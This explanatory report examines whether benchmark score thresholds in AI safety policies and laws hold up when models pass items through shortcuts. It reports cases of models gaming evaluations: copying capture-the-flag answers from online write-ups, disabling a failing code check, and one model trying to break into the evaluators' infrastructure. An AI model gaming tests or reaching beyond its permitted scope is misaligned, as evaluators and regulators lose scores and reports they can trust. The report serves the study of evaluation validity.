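# Can benchmark scores trigger AI safety rules when some correct answers come from shortcuts?

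## What is a benchmark threshold, and how can a correct answer mislead?

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Some AI developers and lawmakers now also use benchmarks to decide when a developer takes on a safety duty. They choose a test and a score, called a benchmark threshold, and the duty applies once a model reaches that score. The AI company Magic, for example, tied further safety testing to a threshold of 50% accuracy.

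The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes developers' safety frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments that a developer will take a stated measure if a model reaches a predefined threshold. When the threshold is a benchmark score, the commitment depends on how well that score reflects the ability people are worried about. The score reflects it less well than it seems to, because a model can get an answer right in many ways, including shortcuts that don't require the ability.

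### From a single item to a score

A benchmark's questions or problems are called its items. On the simplest benchmarks, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and accuracy is the average score. A model that gets 27 of 50 items right has an accuracy of 54%.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, which does not depend on how the model reached it.

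Many newer benchmarks give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work through a long series of steps. The software that provides the tools, runs the test and records the score is called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that these tests measure the harness and the model working together, so the score depends on both. Each run also leaves a transcript, a full record of the model's actions, its outputs and any reasoning it wrote down.

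The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. Evaluators can't observe capabilities directly, so they infer them from scores. A score understates a model's capability when elicitation is poor (too little effort to bring out the model's best performance), and it can overstate it when the model uses shortcuts.

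### One exercise, two runs that both score 1

Capture-the-flag exercises come from cybersecurity training. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a simulated system, and the player has to break in to find it. Cybench is a benchmark of such challenges from past human competitions. In the setup that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, a program marks the model's submission right if it contains the correct flag, ignoring capitalisation, and wrong otherwise.

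In an invented challenge of this type, a shop's website has a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, and the flag is stored in the database.

In one run, the model reads the site's source code and finds the flaw. It enters a fragment of database code where a username should go, and the site returns the table that holds the flag. The model submits the flag and scores 1.

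In another run, the model recognises which competition the challenge came from. It searches the web for the competition's name, downloads a write-up that a contestant posted afterwards, copies the flag and submits it. This run also scores 1. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a real example in a Cybench transcript. OpenAI's GPT-5 fetched online walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", the letters that begin one competition's flags, and submitted the string it found.

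The grader compares only the submitted strings, which are identical, so the difference appears only in the transcripts. This matters when someone uses the score to predict what the model could do elsewhere. A model that can exploit this login form can probably exploit a similar one on a site nobody has written about, but copying the flag is no evidence of that ability.

It gives no reason to rule it out either. The model that copied the flag might have found the flaw unaided if the write-up had not been there. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give a way to measure this, which they call the Mislead gap:

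G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score the model got through the shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task with the shortcut removed. Suppose the evaluators rerun the shop challenge with web access switched off. If the model fails, G is 1 − 0 = 1, and the shortcut accounted for the whole original score. If it succeeds, G is 1 − 1 = 0, and the original score was accurate even though the model took a shortcut. Without a rerun or another fair comparison, evaluators can show that the model took a shortcut but not how much the shortcut raised its score.

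### Five kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is any way of earning credit on an item without the ability that the item's makers wanted to measure. Looking up a flag is one of five kinds:

- Recall of contaminated items, where the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Example: a model met a word problem and its answer, 72, during training, and writes "72" without working anything out.
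- Looking up the answer during the test. Example: OpenAI's o3 had to fix a bug in a software library, and downloaded a newer version in which someone had already fixed it.
- Cues in the wording or the answer options. Example: the correct option is usually the longest one, so the model picks the longest.
- Exploiting the grader or the test environment. Example: OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and disabled the check.
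- Faulty reasoning, or a guess, that lands on the right final answer. Example: a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct.

The o3 and o4-mini examples come from CAISI's own test logs. The other three are illustrations.

Recall and lookup are easy to confuse, partly because evaluators call both "contamination". CAISI calls lookup "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. The two need different remedies. Writing new items after a model has finished training prevents recall, but the model can still look up the answers if someone has posted them online by the time of the test. The answer may also be in the test environment itself. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it. Lookup at least leaves commands in the transcript for a reviewer to read, whereas recall may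 leave no trace.

Which shortcuts work depends heavily on the format of the test item. CAISI saw models combine a cue with a guess by trying to guess Cybench flags from words in the challenge description, but none of those guesses succeeded. A flag is a long string, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

### Cheating, and attempts that fail

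The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word "cheating" only for shortcuts that break a rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or doing something the rules expressly forbid, to reach the goal by a route the task was not supposed to allow. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone. Each of AISI's hacking exercises has a defined scope and a set of rules, so an evaluator can check the model's actions against them.

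By that standard, the model that copied the flag cheated if the rules barred it from searching for solutions or if the search fell outside the task's scope. A model that repeats a memorised answer or picks the longest option has done nothing forbidden.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating more broadly than AISI does. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task's designers wanted to measure and how they built the task, in a way that undermines the measurement, whether or not it breaks a stated rule. AISI's definition suits the question of whether a model stays within its limits, which matters to anyone who deploys it. The broader definition matters more for a benchmark threshold because, as Shao and colleagues point out, ordinary search or file access can follow all the rules and still invalidate the score. It is clearer, though, to call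 the broad category "shortcuts" and keep "cheating" for rule-breaking.

A model can also fail a test by taking an unintended route. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

A failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise a benchmark score, even when the behaviour is worrying. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

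*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study of hacking exercises by the security company Dreadnode, gives every run one of five labels to distinguish attempts from successes. The table applies these labels to an invented test of 20 items.

| Outcome | Credit | Signs of cheating | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Yes | No | 7 |
| Cheated pass | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Cheated fail | No | Yes | 1 |
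| Failed | No | No | 6 |
| Timed out | No | No | 2 |

The pass rate is the share of items that earned credit by any means, here 11 of 20, or 55%. The clean solve rate, which Kouremetis and colleagues call the solve rate, excludes the cheated passes and is 7 of 20, or 35%. The model attempted to cheat on 5 of 20 items, or 25%. If the threshold is 50%, the model's pass rate exceeds it, but its clean solve rate is 15 percentage points too low.

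The clean solve rate is the better of the two numbers, but it doesn't exactly measure a model's true ability. It can be too high because it counts solved items on which nobody detected a shortcut. The Dreadnode auditors looked for web searches for solutions and for probing of the test environment, so a flag that a model had memorised in training would count as a clean solve. The rate can also be too low, because a run with signs of cheating doesn't count as clean even if the model could have solved the item unaided. When the researchers told models not to cheat, cheating fell while clean solve rates held steady or rose, which suggests that the models could probably have solved some of the cheated items without cheating.

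### Why a fixed line needs more than a ranking does

The copied flag damages construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology. Bean and colleagues explain that testers there needed a way to judge tests of things they could not verify directly, such as personality. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define the ability precisely before testing and to explain why the chosen tasks measure it.

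*Validity*, a text from Stanford University, requires that differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. A correlation is not enough. Suppose the models that are best at hacking are also best at finding write-ups. Their scores would then correlate with hacking skill even on a test where no model hacked anything, but that correlation would end once the write-ups disappeared.

How much validity a score needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of the inference. Measurements support a conclusion only together with assumptions, and a more ambitious conclusion needs more assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions and I is the inference. Inferring that one model is better than another takes different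 assumptions from inferring, from the same scores, that a model has reached the level at which we should worry.

Guessing shows the difference most cleanly. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows the answers to a fraction k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest can expect to score

k + (1 − k)/4

Three models that know 40%, 34% and 20% of the answers would then score 55%, 50.5% and 40%. Guessing raises all three scores without changing the ranking, but it puts two of the models over a 50% threshold even though none of them knows half the answers. A model needs to know only a third of the answers to reach 50%.

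The same holds for shortcuts in general. Write each model's score as c + s, where c is what it earned by the intended route and s is what shortcuts added. The gap between two models is then

(c_A − c_B) + (s_A − s_B)

and if shortcuts added the same amount to both, the second bracket is zero. Model A's distance from a fixed line T is

(c_A − T) + s_A

and here there is no second model whose inflation could cancel the first one's. Someone who wants only the ranking can live with a large s as long as it is similar across models. Someone who has to decide whether A has crossed the line needs s to be small, or needs to know its size.

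Shortcuts can distort rankings too. In AISI's tests, the kinds of cheating that models attempt vary widely between models, and a model that is unusually good at finding answers online can outrank one that is better at hacking. Still, there is some evidence that rankings are more robust than absolute scores. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) tested models on different samples of the same data and found that the choice of sample affected rankings less than it affected absolute performance. The study did not examine shortcuts, so it supports the point only by analogy.

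Guessing is also easier to allow for than other shortcuts, because the people setting a threshold know the odds in advance and can raise it accordingly. Nobody knows beforehand how many flags a model will find online or how many answers it has memorised. These numbers also vary between models, so a threshold that allowed for one model's shortcuts may be wrong for its successor, which has different training data and may be better at searching.

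## Which safety frameworks and laws act on benchmark scores?

Only a few AI developers have published a rule that names both a test and a score, and neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, contains one. Where a score does have consequences, it usually does one of three jobs:

- A screening trigger starts closer testing once a model scores above a line.
- A reference comparison lets a developer presume that a model is safe because it scores no higher than another model already judged safe.
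- A rule-out treats a low enough score as evidence that a dangerous capability is absent.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares 12 companies' policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. METR says that xAI and Magic "heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks", unlike most of the others. It also lists seven companies that intend to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests, and neither xAI nor Magic is among them. This matters because a developer that relies on benchmark scores needs to know that its testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

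### Scores that start closer testing

Magic, which builds AI for writing software, set an unusually clear screening trigger in its July 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. The trigger uses LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems labelled by release date so that evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. If a Magic model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it.

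LiveCodeBench measures programming skill, which Magic uses as a proxy for the dangers it is worried about. In the passages that METR quotes, those dangers are cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and run on their own, and possibly assistance with biological weapons. The trigger therefore works only if Magic's models become good at programming before they become dangerous in any of these ways.

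Magic's 50% threshold was close to what leading models scored at the time, which makes it look less arbitrary. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies writing a safety policy, lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, on problems from April to June of that year. Problems from other months may be easier or harder, so scores of 50% on different sets aren't directly comparable.

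Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 uses benchmarks to screen models but doesn't publish a score that triggers further assessment, so outsiders can't check whether a given score should have led to one. The screening, called a "leading indicator" assessment, uses benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering to look for signs that a dangerous capability is emerging. If Microsoft finds such signs, it carries out a deeper assessment and rates the capability as low, medium, high or critical. In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds for this rating because they are more flexible while the science is young.

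The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (10 July 2025) leaves even more to the developer. AI companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show how they comply with the EU AI Act, although doing so isn't conclusive proof that they comply. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose themselves, for example after a certain period or amount of training. Depending on the results, they then widen the assessment or start a full one, but the Code sets no score at which they must do so. It also exempts the lighter tests from the standards of rigour that apply to full evaluations, so the scores used to decide whether to look more closely may be the ones that evaluators have checked least.

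### Scores compared with another model's

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, adopted a Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025 that compares its models with other organisations' models that evaluations have found to be definitely below a dangerous level of capability. If a G42 model performs worse than such a model on relevant open-source benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is also below that level.

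The AI Office's Code has a stricter version. Appendix 2 lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to one particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. If x_i is the new model's score on benchmark i and r_i is the reference model's score, the condition is

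x_i ≤ r_i + ε for every benchmark i

where ε is the negligible margin. The benchmarks have to cover general capabilities as well as those that bear on the risk in question. Suppose the reference model scored 70% on a general test and 41% on a hacking test, and the new model scores 66% and 44%. The new model doesn't meet the condition, because a lower general score can't make up for a higher hacking score. There is still some room for judgement, since the signatory may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.

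The rule compares the new model's test results with a reference model's, not with a fixed number. It can therefore give the wrong result if shortcuts inflated the reference model's scores more than the new model's.

Under the Code, signatories can rely on benchmarks only if they also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no difference in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. They must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for any uncertainty about the reference model or measurement errors. The benchmark runs fall under Measure 3.2, so they must meet the stricter standards that the Code waives for lighter tests.

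A model can qualify as the safe reference if it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the company's report on it. A model can also qualify without that assessment if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out and the signatory has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In both cases, the signatory also needs enough insight into the reference model's design and abilities. Under the Code, a signatory is assumed to have this insight into its own models and into models on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment. G42's presumption, by contrast, relies on a model from an outside organisation.

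Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Measure 3.5 waives this requirement for a model shown to be similarly safe to a reference model. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, signatories have six months to find another or to complete whatever they skipped.

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model from the Code's security measures, which protect against theft among other things, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The clause doesn't mention benchmarks, but a company would probably need test results to show that its model is less capable.

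### Scores low enough to rule a danger out

METR's template uses rule-outs more systematically than any of the company policies above. METR wrote it for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, and it lets them rely on benchmarks that take little effort to run as long as they meet certain conditions. A model has to score below a set figure on every benchmark in two groups, one for general ability and one for specific dangers. The company must also not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. As soon as any of these conditions fails, the company has to start thorough testing, so each figure serves as both a rule-out and a screening trigger.

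METR leaves the figures for each company to fill in, but it gives reference scores and tells companies to set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities well below those scores.

| Danger | Benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory protocols) | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Biological weapons | BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
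| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul (finding security flaws in code) | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

A company that fills in the blanks has to specify the test procedure as well as the number. The ProtocolQA scores for the two models use each model's most common answer in 32 attempts, whereas the BioLP-Bench scores for o1 and GPT-4o come from single attempts. The eyeballvul figures are F1 scores rather than accuracy, and they combine the share of real flaws a model found with the share of its reports that were correct.

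Under the template, a company can make a convincing case that a more capable model lacks a dangerous capability by testing it on tasks that any AI with that capability could very likely do. The company has to show that the model fails these tasks even after the kind of effort that a malicious user with full access to it might make. Failure is good evidence that the capability is absent, but success is much weaker evidence that it is present, because a model that can do one necessary step may not be able to do the rest.

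The template also distinguishes two scores. An early warning threshold is a score below which the company is confident that a model hasn't reached the dangerous level. A hazardous capability indicator is the company's best estimate of what a model at the dangerous level would score. With a hypothetical threshold of 40% and indicator of 70%, the company couldn't tell from a score of 55% whether the model had reached the dangerous level.

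Some leading developers have similarly used numerical lines below a formal threshold that they describe in words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 report on the model's tests, set a line of 50% on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, as one of several checks on whether the model was close to doing an AI researcher's work on its own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0 of September 2025, provides for "alert thresholds" on its early warning tests, which signal that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the company next runs the tests. A score below the alert threshold helps rule this out, and a score above it calls for a closer look.

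### Thresholds written in words

The formal thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are descriptions of what a model could help someone do. METR quotes the ones for biological and similar weapons:

- OpenAI's "High" level, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, is a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
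- Anthropic's CBRN-3 level, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, is a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.
- Google DeepMind's first uplift level, in version 3.0 of its framework, is a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

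No benchmark can show directly whether help is "meaningful" or "significant", so the company has to judge that from several kinds of evidence. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials in which novices worked with the model's help, testing how well the model could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Shortcuts could inflate the LAB-Bench score without changing the company's judgement if the people making it noticed that the score didn't fit the other results. Under a rule like Magic's, the score alone decides the outcome, so other results couldn't correct for an inflated score.

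METR surveyed these versions in December 2025, and some have since changed or are about to. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

xAI is the other company that METR singles out for its use of numbers, but the main numbers it has published measure something else. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets two lines for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 queries on restricted subjects, and it must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true.

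Both lines concern how a model behaves. A model with all the knowledge needed to design a weapon meets the first one if it reliably refuses to share it, and a model that knows nothing fails if it tries to answer. The numbers therefore don't measure whether a model has a dangerous capability, and, unlike Magic's threshold, they aren't based on benchmark accuracy. In the sentence that METR quotes, xAI also leaves itself some latitude by describing thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize" to manage safety.

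### What the law requires

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

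The only number in the article is a threshold for training computation. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Shortcuts on a test can't affect this figure, because it doesn't depend on test results. It is also a rough guide to ability, since two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly if one had better training data.

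Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models on record. This standard rises as the leading models improve, so a fixed accuracy threshold would gradually fall below it, and someone would have to keep raising the threshold.

Article 52 requires a company whose model meets the Article 51 condition to notify the Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). A benchmark result can therefore count as evidence for a designation, although the Act doesn't specify a sufficient score.

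The European Commission could add one without a new law. Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and Article 52 gives it a similar power over Annex XIII. In its published FAQ, the Commission says it might change the compute threshold or introduce additional thresholds. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This comes close to requiring construct validity, and a test that a model can pass by looking up the answers would probably not meet that standard.

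The Code of Practice leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Companies can use benchmark scores as the measure, but they don't have to. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might put the Code into practice, proposes a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

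Unlike Magic's line, this one defines the difficulty of the challenges by how long people need for them, eight hours, so the 50% has a meaning outside one particular benchmark. Another difference is that crossing this line leads directly to safeguards. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it, and before releasing it, must check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR offers the document only as an example and says it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

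SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also lets large developers set their own thresholds. Section 22757.12 requires them to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds can have several tiers. The section doesn't specify a test or a score, but it requires developers to comply with the framework they publish. If a company covered by the law set a threshold of 50% on some benchmark in its framework, it would be legally required to follow that threshold.

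### The closest the EU has come to an accuracy line

The most concrete proposal for using accuracy figures in EU regulation is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It sets out a method for deciding which models have the high-impact capabilities that Article 51 of the AI Act refers to. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under the Act.

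They suggest testing in steps, so that weaker models can be ruled out with less testing. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, isn't presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model that gets past this step takes GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions with a cut-off of 40%, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a cut-off of 45%. They use these cut-offs to rule models out and describe the percentages as purely illustrative.

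The remaining models receive a combined score. The authors use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of test scores along which a group of models differs most. In their worked example, with each score written as a fraction of 1, it gives

Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where G is the score on GPQA-diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on the hardest level of MATH and H on HumanEval, a programming test. The threshold is the combined score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. The authors use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

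A hypothetical model that scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 54% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would have a combined score of 1.23 and count as having high-impact capabilities. If 10 percentage points of its GPQA-diamond score came from shortcuts, its combined score without them would be 0.90, which is below the threshold.

Unlike the fixed percentages in the earlier steps, a threshold set at GPT-4o's score offers some protection against this, as any comparison between two models does. That protection is lost if the newer model saw more of the test questions in training than GPT-4o did.

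To address contamination, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that regulators consider hidden test questions, forbid companies to train on the test set, and update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Their section on gaming, however, deals mainly with companies that try to score too low in order to avoid the extra duties. Other texts also focus on results that understate a model's ability. Under METR's template, companies review transcripts for simple failures that might hide a model's ability, and the Code's explanation of its safety margin uses the example of an evaluation that didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. The Code's standards for full evaluations are more balanced, since they include keeping test data out of training and inspecting the record of a model's actions in detail.

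People who write safety rules understandably worry more about missing a dangerous model than about flagging a harmless one. Vanschoren points out that an overly broad classification could also disproportionately burden developers, especially small ones.

In 2026, the discussion in Brussels was mostly about the compute threshold. An internal Commission note listed reviewing it among the year's priorities and placed work on the systemic-risk criteria after it, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, though he expected tens of models to pass it within months. The only figure in the July consolidated text is still 10^25 operations.

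Test results have nevertheless gained legal weight, because the AI Office can now demand to see them. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some asked about safety and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

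## How much do shortcuts inflate scores when models can use tools?

When a company answers the AI Office's questions with a pass rate, that rate can be accurate and still include items that its model looked up. The number of such items depends on the test, the model and its tools. The best evidence comes from Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises, because three groups have searched its transcripts for shortcuts. They reported rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

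These figures conflict less than they seem to because the groups counted different things under different conditions. In the study with the highest figure, models could search the web, weren't told not to look up solutions, and got credit however they found the flag. Passes with signs of a shortcut made up about 15 percentage points of the average score. Where evaluators read the transcripts and excluded the cheating they detected, the results had no known inflation, although the models still tried to cheat.

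### Three audits of the same exercises

CAISI ran an AI tool over old test logs to look for cheating, and human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. Models had solved a Cybench exercise with a flag or walkthrough from the web in only four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier o3. Hamin and Edelman put this at 0.3% of logs, which implies a total between 1,100 and 1,600. They call the figure a lower bound because the tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a flag on at least one exercise.

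In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues published Meerkat, an audit of several benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on public write-ups or on overwriting the tests. Those 16 runs came from four models.

In a controlled experiment for the Dreadnode study of July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven providers the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench exercises under three prompts. The baseline prompt had no instruction about cheating, and the other two forbade it, one more sternly. Each model tried each exercise once under each prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs, 506 of them with the baseline prompt. A run could last up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, and every model had a command line and tools for searching and reading the web.

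The models passed 210 of the 506 runs with the baseline prompt, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of a shortcut. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, and their average clean solve rate was 26.1%. The table shows the baseline results for six of the models.

| Model | Passes (of 23) | Clean solves (of 23) | Exercises with a shortcut attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 30.4% |
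| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have an 83% pass rate, but their clean solve rates are 65% and 35%, respectively. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have equal pass rates, but only a fifth of GPT-5.4's passes were clean, compared with nearly all of Gemini's. Knowing only the average inflation would not be enough to correct any of these four scores.

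The figures for single models are rough because each model tried each exercise only once. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four exercises out of 23 by chance alone. GPT-5.4's pass rate was five times its clean solve rate, but the ratio would have been 2.5 if two of its eight shortcut passes had been clean. The pooled figure of 78 in 210 is much less affected by chance.

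The shortcuts were also concentrated in a few exercises. No model solved any of five exercises cleanly with the baseline prompt, yet the models passed them 40 times using shortcuts, just over half of the 78 shortcut passes. Another exercise had 14 passes and no shortcut attempts. Shortcuts added most to the score where the intended route was hardest, so a benchmark with more such exercises would probably have shown more inflation.

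In two transcripts, the grader gave full credit both to a model that had done a good part of the work itself before taking a shortcut and to one that had not. The first, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on an exercise for more than 200 messages before it searched for the exercise by name. It found a write-up with the trick it was missing, adapted it and got the flag. The second, Claude Opus 4.8, gave up on a different exercise after about 40 messages, downloaded the organisers' own solutions and found the flag written out in one of them.

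Dreadnode sells security evaluation, so it gains if customers distrust ordinary benchmark scores. Its staff also decided what counted as a shortcut, with help from an AI judge whose accuracy they hadn't tested separately. But they published their prompts' wording, the judge's main rules and the results for every model and every exercise, so outsiders can see where the 37.1% comes from.

### Where a factor of 100 comes from

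Dreadnode's 37.1% and CAISI's 0.3% aren't directly comparable, because Dreadnode divided by passes and CAISI divided by all runs, including those the model failed. As a share of all baseline runs, Dreadnode's 78 shortcut passes come to 15.4%, which is about 50 times CAISI's figure, whereas the ratio of the original percentages is about 120. Meerkat also divided by successful runs, so its 3.4% is directly comparable with Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is about 11 times as high.

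Kouremetis and colleagues say that their rates are higher partly because they counted attempts as well as successes. That applies to their 33.0% figure, the share of baseline runs in which a model tried a shortcut, but it can't explain the 37.1%, which leaves out every failed run. A strict rule about searches raises the 37.1%. If a model searched for an exercise by name, found nothing, and then solved it honestly, the judge still counted the pass as cheated. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat counted only confirmed downloads of write-ups.

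The tools differed too. CAISI's models reached the web through the command line or by writing code, whereas Dreadnode's had a search tool ready to use. Of the 167 baseline runs with a shortcut attempt, 161 involved the web. CAISI also used all 40 exercises, while Dreadnode used only the 23 of medium difficulty.

The choice of models may explain much of the gap between the two studies. CAISI's logs mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025, and the only two that succeeded with a web search were among the newest. Most of Dreadnode's models came out later. DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies and was not found passing a Cybench exercise by a shortcut in either. That fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because it is only one model and it passed nothing in Dreadnode's baseline.

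Instructions also affect how often models take shortcuts. Some evaluators routinely tell models not to cheat, and in Dreadnode's data the share of passes with a shortcut fell to 5.9% under the strictest prompt, close to Meerkat's figure. No one has varied the other factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap each explains.

The baseline prompt didn't forbid web searches, so a model that looked up a write-up broke no stated rule. Kouremetis and colleagues call this "cheating", which is unfair, although the lookup still invalidates the measurement.

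CAISI's 0.3% is a lower bound for one set of mostly older models. Dreadnode's figure of 15.4 percentage points is closer to an upper bound for its conditions, because some of the 78 passes would probably have happened without the shortcut. If a threshold uses raw pass rates from a recent model with web access, the test conditions are much closer to Dreadnode's than to CAISI's.

### Attempts that don't reach the published score

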